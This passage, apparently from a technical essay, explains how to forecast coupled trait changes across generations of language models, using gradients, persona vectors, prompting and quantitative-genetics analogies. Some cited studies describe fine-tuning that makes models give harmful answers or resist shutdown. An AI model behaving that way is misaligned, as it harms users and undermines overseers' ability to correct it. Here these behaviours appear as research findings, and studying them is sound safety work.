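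A filter can only choose among texts that the model has written. Other kinds of training change the weights in ways that the model's own text would never suggest, and for these the trait gradients are a better guide. A trait's gradient is the list of rates at which the trait changes as each weight changes. Let g be the gradient of formality and h the gradient of hedging. If training changes the weights by a small amount Δ, then to a first approximation

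change in formality = g·Δ

change in hedging = h·Δ.

The dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries.

Suppose training pushes formality directly by taking a small step of size η along its gradient, so that Δ = ηg. Formality then changes by η(g·g) and hedging by η(g·h). For each point of formality gained, hedging changes by

(g·h) / (g·g).

Two traits whose gradients have an inner product of zero are uncoupled under this push.

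Drift takes a different step. The finite sample of training texts adds a random step ηε, where ε averages zero and has covariance matrix Σ. The covariance of the two changes is

E[(g·ηε)(h·ηε)] = η² gᵀΣh.

The expression gᵀΣh is again an inner product of the gradients, but one that gives more weight to the directions in which training noise is large. If the noise were equal and independent in every weight, drift and a direct push would agree about which traits are coupled. Otherwise they can disagree completely, even in a model with only two weights. Suppose the noise has a variance of 4 in the first weight and 1 in the second:

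| Gradient of formality | Gradient of hedging | Change in hedging per point of formality under a push | Correlation under drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.6 |
| (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −0.6 | 0 |

In the top row, increasing the first weight raises both traits, while increasing the second raises formality and lowers hedging. A push along formality's gradient changes both weights equally, so the effects on hedging cancel. Drift moves the first weight more than the second, so the traits tend to rise and fall together. In the bottom row, the push changes the second weight twice as much as the first, and hedging falls. Under drift, however, the covariance between the traits is 4 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 × (−2) = 0. A developer who had seen only drifting chains would wrongly expect that making this model more formal would leave hedging unchanged.

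In the standard theory of breeding, selection and drift act on the same inherited variation, so both depend on the same matrix G and this disagreement does not arise. Filtering a model's own text resembles selection in this way. If the filter favours each text in proportion to how much training on it would raise formality, it moves the weights along Σg on average, and hedging changes in proportion to gᵀΣh, as it does under drift. Co-drift in replicate chains therefore predicts the effects of filtering better than the effects of training on specially written formal answers.

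Developers usually train on formal texts rather than directly along a trait's gradient. The step then comes from the gradient of the training loss on those texts, and its inner product with h predicts the change in hedging. To predict drift, the experimenter calculates the steps for many batches written by the starting model, takes the inner product of each step with g and with h, and correlates the two lists. These calculations require no training, but they do require a smooth measure of each trait, such as the difference between the log probabilities of a hedged and an unhedged answer, rather than a judge's yes or no.

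### How far the first step carries

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested such a forecast on a 14-billion-parameter model. Training on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf measured this tendency for 75 groups of prompts as the log probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones. The forecast for each group was the inner product of this measure's gradient with the first training step. Nadaf then trained the model and measured the change at six points, the last after 375 steps. Across the groups, forecasts and actual changes correlated at 0.77 to 0.80.

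Most of that success came from identifying prompts on which the measure moves easily, whatever the training data, much as an animal's initial popularity predicted how far its popularity would fluctuate in control training. Nadaf repeated the forecast for the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, which should do much less harm. The forecasts for the two datasets correlated at 0.99 across the groups, and the average difference between them was about 7 per cent of their size. The first step on ordinary harmless chat pointed slightly more towards misalignment than the first step on insecure code.

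The models' behaviour also did not match the small difference between the datasets. A judge found misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of cases after training on insecure code and in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the course version, the reverse of the expected order. Anyone using gradients to predict hedging should therefore also run the calculation for an unrelated style, such as the nautical texts, and rely only on the difference between the two results.

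A calculation at the starting model also describes only the beginning of training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a first-order formula for changes in an alignment score, assuming that training examples influence one another in roughly the same way throughout. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) explains how a forecast of no change can fail. The first step may be almost at right angles to the directions that matter for a trait, but the curvature of the training loss can bend the later path towards them. When the first-order term is zero, the change initially grows with the square of the amount of training, so doubling a short training run roughly quadruples the change.

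### Directions in the model's activity

Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*, as the model processes text. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions in these activations that correspond to traits. To find one, the experimenter prompts the model to show a trait, then to suppress it, and takes the difference between the average activations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the vectors predicted and controlled personality shifts from narrow fine-tuning. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that they can also identify training data that will bring out a given persona, and that combining such vectors with gradients is more accurate.

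To forecast a push, the experimenter runs the formal training texts through the starting model and subtracts the average activations for the model's usual answers from the average for these texts. If the difference points along both the formality vector and the hedging vector, both traits should rise. To forecast drift, the experimenter repeats the calculation for many batches of the model's own text and correlates the differences' projections onto the formality vector with their projections onto the hedging vector.

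A simpler forecast uses the angle between two traits' vectors. Traits with similar vectors should move together. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested this idea against four others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. They trained models on 49 of these values, one at a time, and used dilemmas in which two values conflict to measure how each run shifted the model's choices on all 66. They did this with four base models and two training methods.

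They then tried to predict the shifts from similarities between the values' written descriptions, examples of behaviour that follows or opposes each value, the weight changes from small training runs on those examples, persona vectors, and gradients. Predictions from the best methods based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the real shifts, compared with 0.05 for predictions from the written descriptions.

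A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. That is enough to decide which pairs to test first, but not to declare a pair safe. The figure for descriptions suggests that related-sounding names are a poor basis for choosing pairs.

The angle between values A and B is the same in either order, but training on A need not affect B as much as training on B affects A. This asymmetry explains little of the shortfall here, since Liu and colleagues calculated that a perfect symmetric measure would have scored far above 0.45. The dilemmas make the model choose between two values, so it cannot gain on all of them, and a general effect of training will not make every pair look coupled. But the forced choice may also hide cases where two values would rise together in ordinary conversation.

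The pattern of similarities between persona vectors was much the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, so a forecast from one model may be somewhat useful for another. The vectors also seem durable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in a model's original training still steered the finished model. However, a vector can still steer a model after new training data stop moving the model along it.

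A forecast based on the angle between two trait directions can miss a coupling entirely. In Hahm and colleagues' steering experiment, removing all overlap between the directions did not eliminate the link between the traits, even though the forecast would have been zero.

### Adding the data's activations to the model

Another possible forecast steers the starting model with a summary of the training data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged the model's activations at the last word or symbol of each training example, added a multiple of this average to the model's activations, and asked it test questions. To forecast whether formality and hedging are coupled, an experimenter would use formal texts as the data and measure hedging in the answers.

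Wang and colleagues tried it on training sets that seem unrelated to a preference but can still change it. For Qwen3-14B, the percentages of answers naming the preferred animal, place or person were:

| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

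The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but missed most of the change, and the forecast for New York was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the added activations and took the best result as the forecast, so even these figures may overstate the method's accuracy. For New York, the forecast took about 460 seconds of computing and the training about 1,700. Forecasting therefore saves little if a developer has to train the model anyway, but it is more useful for screening many datasets.

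### Borrowing a pattern from other models

A laboratory that has already trained similar models can use those runs to calibrate a forecast. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on examples of one trait in one subject, such as unsafe medical advice, and measured the same trait in others, such as advice on home repairs. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. For each pair of subjects, the rates lay close to one line after a transformation:

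Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. With invented values of a = −0.5 and b = 0.6 for the line, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe repair advice 31 per cent of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84 per cent, the repair rate would rise to 54 per cent.

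Mukherjee and colleagues tested each line by fitting it to four models and predicting the fifth. The median share of variance explained was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Some models departed from the pattern. For example, when models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four.

Coupling depends on the training procedure as well as the starting model. With medical training and repair questions, updating only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and updating only the last three gave 0.37. A forecast calibrated on one choice of layers could therefore be too high or too low for another.

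An experimenter could fit the same kind of line to formality and hedging, but the relationship between two different traits may be less regular than that between one trait in two subjects. The method also needs a separate forecast of formality before it can predict hedging. And because it compares runs with different amounts of training on formality, it describes how hedging responds to that training, which need not match how the two traits drift together.

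### Prompting for one trait and watching the other

Prompting can reveal a coupling without any training or access to the model's internals. The experimenter instructs the starting model to write formally, asks it questions that allow hedging, and compares the answers with those the model gives under a neutral instruction. An instruction to use nautical metaphors controls for unrelated changes in style.

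Hahm and colleagues tried this on models that had been trained on documents about their invented characters, but not yet on the behaviours. For each character, they wrote three instructions that asked for one behaviour without mentioning the other, and sampled 100 answers with each. The unmentioned behaviour appeared in 56 per cent of answers for Acaciawl, 47 per cent for Quanquer and 45 per cent for Ducky. It never appeared in answers from the model that had not been trained on the documents.

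Prompting thus revealed all three links that later training brought out and that replicate chains would have missed. But these couplings are strong, so the result is less informative about weak links or about how often prompting would suggest a link that training does not produce. Prompting the model to love cats and then asking about trees would test for such false links, since training on cats did not bring out the acacia.

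A prompt and a training run can also have different effects because a prompt's effect depends on how the model interprets the instruction. A model told to be formal may imitate a cautious lawyer, while the planned training texts come from confident encyclopedias. A prompt can also miss an effect of training when the data carry a trait without expressing it, as with the number sequences of Vo and colleagues. A tester looking for an owl-related trait would have no reason to prompt the model for numbers.

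Screening 20 traits in both directions means testing 380 combinations. At 100 answers each, that takes 38,000 answers, fewer than Guo and colleagues generated for a single generation of one chain. Testing both directions is worthwhile because a link may show in only one, as Ducky's did.

### Reading the training text

The easiest way to forecast coupling is to give the training text to a person or a language model and ask what else training on it will change. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of forecaster in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used an automated search to produce 6,575 small datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, that look ordinary but bring out one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or writing as if from the nineteenth century.

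Machine-learning researchers then read a selection from 64 of these datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would bring out. Ye and colleagues excluded four participants who failed an attention check, leaving 21 participants and 168 guesses. Many datasets bring out several behaviours, so a guess counted as correct if it named any of them, and random guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86 per cent.

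Half is too low a standard, because 67 per cent of the datasets in the study made the model resist shutdown, and anyone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. The language model often gave that answer, which accounted for most of its correct answers beyond the target behaviours. The stricter score counts only the behaviour for which the search had chosen the dataset. On that score, the language model was right in 57 per cent of trials and the researchers in 21 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. The language model therefore found real information in the text, but the researchers found little.

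The test is harder than most because the search favoured datasets whose effects readers would not expect, although choosing from a list of eight behaviours makes it easier. An experimenter can use the same format for coupling by showing the reader a set of formal training texts and a list of the other 19 traits. The list should include traits that the experimenter does not expect to move. The reader should also see texts in an unrelated style, because a reader who predicts more hedging from both sets of texts is only forecasting a general effect of training.

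Reading the batches is less useful for predicting drift. Two batches that the same model wrote under the same procedure differ only by chance, so a reader would have to notice that one contains slightly more formal prose and work out the consequences. Counting the traits in each batch is more reliable and also gives the covariances used in the response equation.

Side effects often depend more on the data than on the particular model. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on each dataset, 72 per cent of the datasets had a detectable effect on all five. They also used three language models to rate how surprising each dataset was. Among the datasets that misled all three, only 53 per cent had a detectable effect on all five trained models. So the effects that are hardest to predict from the text also depend more on the starting model. Some datasets failed to reproduce their effect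 even when Ye and colleagues trained the same model on them again. A forecast may therefore be right on average even if one training run seems to refute it, so testing it requires repeated runs.

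## Scoring a forecast and how long it stays valid

Before testing a forecast on new chains, the experimenter should write down the pairs of traits, the sign and size of each expected correlation, the training procedure, the generation to be scored and the scoring rule. Without this record, the experimenter can pick the pairs that happened to match and call the forecast a success. The chains must be new because a forecast built on old chains, or adjusted to fit them, will also fit the chance co-drift in them.

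The registered sizes should allow for measurement error. In the earlier example with reliabilities of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.7 appears as 0.42, so 0.42 is the figure to register.

### Five traits and ten pairs

A forecast is only useful if it beats cheaper ones. The cheapest predicts no coupling at all. Another is the guess of someone who sees only the names of the traits, and a third uses the correlations across existing models. Suppose an experimenter registers all of these for five traits and then runs 20 fresh chains, with these invented results:

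| Pair | Forecast | Guess from names | Existing models | New chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, hedging | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Formality, length | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Formality, warmth | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Formality, flattery | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Hedging, length | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hedging, warmth | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Hedging, flattery | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
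| Length, warmth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Length, flattery | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Warmth, flattery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Sum of squared errors** | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.27 | |

The forecast did well compared with predicting no coupling, which gives a sum of 1.04. It did only slightly better than the guess from names, and worse than the existing models. It lost to the existing models overall because of its error on the pair hedging and length. On the other nine pairs, its errors sum to 0.11, against 0.26 for the existing models.

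Even a perfect forecast would have errors, because 20 chains give only a rough estimate of each correlation. With n chains and a true correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate is about (1 − ρ²)²/(n − 1). If all ten forecasts were exactly right, the squared errors would sum to about 0.45 on average, so a total of 0.47 is no reason to reject the forecast as a whole. The forecast for hedging and length was probably wrong, though. If the two traits were uncoupled, the chance of 20 chains giving a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.6 would be only about 0.5 per cent. Allowing for the ten pairs raises that to about 5 per cent.

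### Pairs that share a trait

Each trait appears in four of the ten pairs, so the pairs are not ten independent tests. Suppose a forecaster predicts only that formality is coupled with each of the other four traits, and those four pairs turn out to have the highest correlations. The p-value is 1/5, because the forecaster's only choice was which of the five traits to pair with the others. Treating the pairs as independent would give a p-value of 1/210, or about 0.005, because there are 210 ways to choose four pairs out of ten.

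The remedy is a Mantel test, which shuffles the trait names and reassigns each pair's forecast to match. If "formality" becomes "warmth" and "hedging" becomes "length", the forecast for formality and hedging now applies to warmth and length, and every other forecast involving formality now involves warmth. Five traits can be arranged in 120 ways. As in the swapping test, the experimenter counts how many arrangements agree with the results at least as well as the true one.

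In the example, the forecast and the results correlate at 0.71 across the ten pairs. An ordinary one-sided test, which treats the pairs as independent, gives p = 0.011. Five of the 120 arrangements, including the true one, give a correlation at least this high, so the correct p-value is 5/120, or 0.042. The other four all put hedging where the forecast had formality, so the forecast may have identified the right group of traits but the wrong trait at its centre.

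With four traits, the lowest possible p-value is 1/24. This minimum is higher if the forecast treats some traits alike, because swapping their names leaves the forecast unchanged.

### Outcomes of single chains

A correct covariance matrix predicts how chains scatter, and any one chain can still go the other way. In the running text example, ten generations of 1,000 texts give variances of 21 for formality and 16 for hedging, with a covariance of 6. Suppose one chain gains 5 points of formality relative to the shared trend and loses 4 of hedging. To see how surprising that is, the experimenter calculates the squared distance from the trend in units of the predicted spread. For deviations x and y, these variances and this covariance give

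d² = (16x² − 12xy + 21y²)/300.

Here d² is 3.25. If drift is normally distributed, a fraction exp(−d²/2) of chains, or 20 per cent, should land at least this far from the forecast, so this chain is no evidence against it. Only 5 per cent of chains should have a d² above 5.99.

Across 20 chains, the values of d² should add up to about 40, and 95 per cent of the time to between 24 and 59. A higher total means the chains scattered more widely than predicted, and a lower one means they scattered less. The total is a weak test of the coupling, though. If the variances were right, the expected total would be 45 for uncoupled traits and 50 for a true covariance of −6 instead of 6, both within that range. The experimenter therefore has to check the correlation as well. The forecast correlation is 0.33, and 95 per cent of samples of 20 chains should give a value between −0.13 and 0.67. That range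 includes zero, so testing such a weak coupling takes more than 20 chains.

The predicted spread must include measurement error and allow for filtering. If a filter keeps 700 of every 1,000 texts, the next model trains on a smaller sample, and all the variances and covariances from drift grow by 43 per cent. Chantepie and Chevin describe a similar effect in animals. Selection acts partly on differences that offspring do not inherit, and these differences increase drift by making some parents contribute more offspring than others.

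### Forecasting the response to a push

Forecasts of a response also contain error because the experimenter knows the covariance only approximately. Pelabon, Albertsen and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative assessment of observed versus predicted responses to selection*, give equations that combine this uncertainty with the effects of sampling during selection in breeding experiments.

The same reasoning works for text. Suppose a filter selects for formality alone, with a selection gradient of 0.2. The covariance between formality and hedging across texts is 0.06, so hedging should rise by 0.06 × 0.2, or 1.2 points, per generation, and by 6 points over five. If the experimenter estimated the covariance from about 450 texts, its standard error is 0.01, which gives the forecast a standard error of 0.01 × 0.2 × 5, or 1 point. With 1,000 surviving texts per generation, drift gives hedging a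 standard deviation of 2.8 points. The combined standard deviation is √(1² + 2.8²), or 3.0 points, so a single chain could gain anywhere from 0 to 12 points of hedging and still be within two standard deviations of the forecast.

Averaging ten chains cuts the drift to 0.9 points but does not reduce the error in the covariance. The range for the average is then 3.4 to 8.6 points. Beyond ten chains, labelling more texts helps more than running more chains.

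### What breeders found

Breeders have compared such forecasts with results since the 1950s, and Bohren and colleagues review several early cases. In 1953 Reeve and Robertson selected fruit flies for wing length and, in separate lines, for thorax length. The responses agreed well with the genetic correlation they had estimated in the founding population. In the 1957 bristle experiment described earlier, by Clayton, Knight, Morris and Robertson, only upward selection had a correlated effect. Their results were erratic, and they concluded that drift may matter a great deal when the genetic correlation is low. That makes sense because a lower correlation reduces the expected correlated response but not the drift around it.

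These early comparisons lacked a proper interval around the forecast. Pelabon and colleagues supplied one in an experiment on the flowers of *Dalechampia*, a genus of tropical vines. They estimated the covariance matrix in two closely related species by crossing many parents, then selected upwards and downwards for four rounds. The direct and correlated responses all stayed within the prediction intervals, which were wide. But when the researchers analysed the data together, the responses in both species were lopsided and smaller than predicted. Falling inside a wide interval is therefore weak support for a forecast, and pooling many outcomes can reveal an error that no single outcome shows. The researchers consider drift likely to be a dominant source of uncertainty in plant experiments of typical size.

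A forecast failed more plainly in a Japanese fish, the medaka. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* (Le Rouzic, Renneville and colleagues, 2020) describes three lines, one bred from large fish, one from small fish and a control line from fish chosen regardless of size. The researchers excluded fish still immature at about 75 days from all three lines. They estimated the covariance matrix from the control line and the generations before the split, so the selected fish could not influence the forecast. Size and early maturity had a genetic correlation of 0.87, so the large line should have matured earlier and the small line later.

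After six rounds of selection, the large line had increased in size less than predicted, and the small line was no smaller than the control. In both lines, maturity changed in the opposite direction to the forecast. The 95 per cent intervals allowed for drift and for error in the covariance matrix, yet the large line fell well outside them on both traits, and the small line was at their edge. Le Rouzic and colleagues considered thirteen possible explanations and found none convincing.

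The fish results contradict the forecast, but they do not show that the coupling runs in the opposite direction. When the researchers simulated drift without selection, the range of outcomes included the genetic change in maturity seen in each line. Each treatment also had only one line. The controls were essential because the share of mature fish fell from 95 to 75 per cent in one generation in all three lines, then recovered to 90.

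*Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* describes a nematode experiment in which the ancestral covariance matrix did better. Three populations lived in high salt for 50 generations. Assuming that the matrix stayed constant, the researchers calculated the selection that would have produced the observed changes and compared it with the selection expected from the ancestors. The two estimates agreed for every trait in at least one of the three populations. Agreement in one population is a lenient standard, however, and the estimates for body size and one rate of switching between movements disagreed in two of the three.

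Le Rouzic and colleagues' summary of the wider record is that breeding theory predicts short-term direct responses convincingly and correlated responses at least in direction, but can fail when selection acts on several traits at once. A developer could reasonably start with similar expectations for a model and trust the predicted sign of a correlated response more than its predicted size.

### Why the covariance changes

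Even an accurate forecast stays valid for only a limited time. Clayton and Robertson (1957) explain in *An experimental check on quantitative genetical theory II* that the theory predicts change from variances and covariances, which depend on gene frequencies, and that selection changes those frequencies.

In the running example, 40 per cent of formal texts hedge, compared with 11.4 per cent of informal ones. If a filter favours formal texts without regard to hedging, and each model copies the surviving texts faithfully, the covariance between formality and hedging is 0.286 × p(1 − p), where p is the share of formal texts. The covariance rises from 0.060 to 0.071 as the formal share grows from 30 to 50 per cent, then falls to 0.026 at 90 per cent. The slope of hedging on formality stays at 0.29 throughout. A forecast of the slope would therefore stay accurate for longer than a forecast of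 the covariance, at least until later models begin to hedge more often or less often within formal texts.

Genetic covariances are likely to change faster than variances. Suppose 50 genes affect two traits equally strongly, with 30 raising both traits and 20 raising one and lowering the other. Each gene adds one unit to the variance of each trait, so each variance is 50. The covariance is only 30 − 20 = 10, because the two groups of genes partly cancel. If chance raises or lowers each gene's contribution by 20 per cent, the variance typically changes by 3 per cent and the covariance by 14. Bohren and colleagues conclude that forecasts of correlated responses become invalid much sooner than forecasts of direct ones, and that long-range forecasts would need new estimates in every generation. Forecasts stay valid for longer when more genes affect the traits.

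Two populations with the same covariance can also differ in how predictable they are, so an experimenter who knows only the covariance cannot tell how soon the forecast will fail. If ten genes raise both traits and none has opposing effects, the covariance is again 10, but the same chance changes alter it by only 6 per cent. Gromko made the related argument in 1995 that sampling can make correlated responses unpredictable even when two traits share genes.

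Selecting for two traits at once may weaken their correlation. Gene variants that raise both traits have the greatest advantage, so they spread to the whole population first and then stop contributing to the covariance. Bohren and colleagues note that the covariance may rise at first if those variants are rare. Sheridan and Barker (1974), in *Two-trait Selection and the Genetic Correlation II*, say that breeders generally expected such a decline on little experimental evidence. A filter that rewards both formality and hedging might similarly weaken the correlation between them in text.

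### When the covariance stays stable

In *Stability of the G-matrix in a population experiencing pleiotropic mutation, stabilizing selection*, Jones, Arnold and Bürger (2003) used computer simulations to find out when a covariance matrix stays stable. Each simulated animal had 50 genes, all affecting the same two traits. Selection favoured a fixed combination of trait values. Jones and colleagues let each population evolve for 10,000 generations to reach a balance between mutation, selection and drift, then followed it for at least 2,000 more.

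A covariance matrix for two traits can be drawn as an ellipse whose long axis points in the direction individuals vary most. Jones and colleagues measured how far that axis turned from one generation to the next as they varied the correlation in selection and in mutation. Selection could favour animals that were high on both traits or low on both, and mutations could tend to change both traits in the same direction.

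| Correlation in selection | Correlation in mutation | Average turn per generation, effective population 342 | Average turn per generation, effective population 2,731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.1° | 7.6° |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.5° | 1.2° |
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.6° | 1.7° |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.3° | 0.6° |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7° | 0.3° |

In the small population, correlated mutation stabilized the axis more than correlated selection did, and the axis was most stable when both were present. When their correlations had opposite signs, the axis became less stable. The size of the ellipse depended almost entirely on drift. It changed by 5 to 7 per cent per generation in the small population, however stable the axis was, and by about 2 per cent in the large one. A forecast could therefore remain accurate about which traits move together after it has become inaccurate about how far they move.

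The axis turned most when the ellipse was nearly round, which is when its direction matters least. Long, narrow ellipses were the most stable. By analogy, a strong coupling should be easier to forecast over many generations than a weak one.

Ten stable generations do not show that a matrix is permanent. In some simulated runs, the axis kept nearly the same direction for hundreds of generations and then swung wildly. Jones and colleagues also simulated only selection towards a fixed target. A filter that keeps pushing a trait upwards is closer to the selection Bohren and colleagues studied, under which covariances can change quickly.

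Long-range forecasts also rely on selection staying constant, as *Predicting long-term response to selection* points out. Even when breeders apply the same rule every generation, natural selection may come to oppose it. In a chain of model generations, a filter for formal text loses its effect as nearly all texts become formal.

### How long forecasts might last in chains

The following claims about language models are conjecture. In a restarted chain, every generation trains a fresh copy of the same model, so a given batch of text should change the traits in much the same way each time. The starting model would then recreate the same association between traits in every generation, much as correlated mutation does. The forecast should stay valid as long as the texts resemble those the starting model writes. In a continual chain, the weights change, which also changes the trait gradients and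 the pattern of training noise, so forecasts should expire sooner. Saturation would make forecasts invalid in either kind of chain.

An experimenter can test this by repeating the single-generation forecast from the generation-5 model and comparing the covariances with those from generation 0. In a restarted chain, each trained copy still starts from the original model, but its training texts come from the generation-5 model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.7 to 0.3, the experimenter needs about 54 copies at each of the two generations, even with perfect measurement.

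The fresh chains can also show when a forecast stops holding, provided the experimenter scores early and late changes separately. Suppose two freely drifting traits are coupled at 0.7 for five generations and then become uncoupled. Their changes over all ten generations still have an expected correlation of 0.35, because the later generations do not undo the earlier co-drift, while their changes between generations 5 and 10 have an expected correlation of zero.
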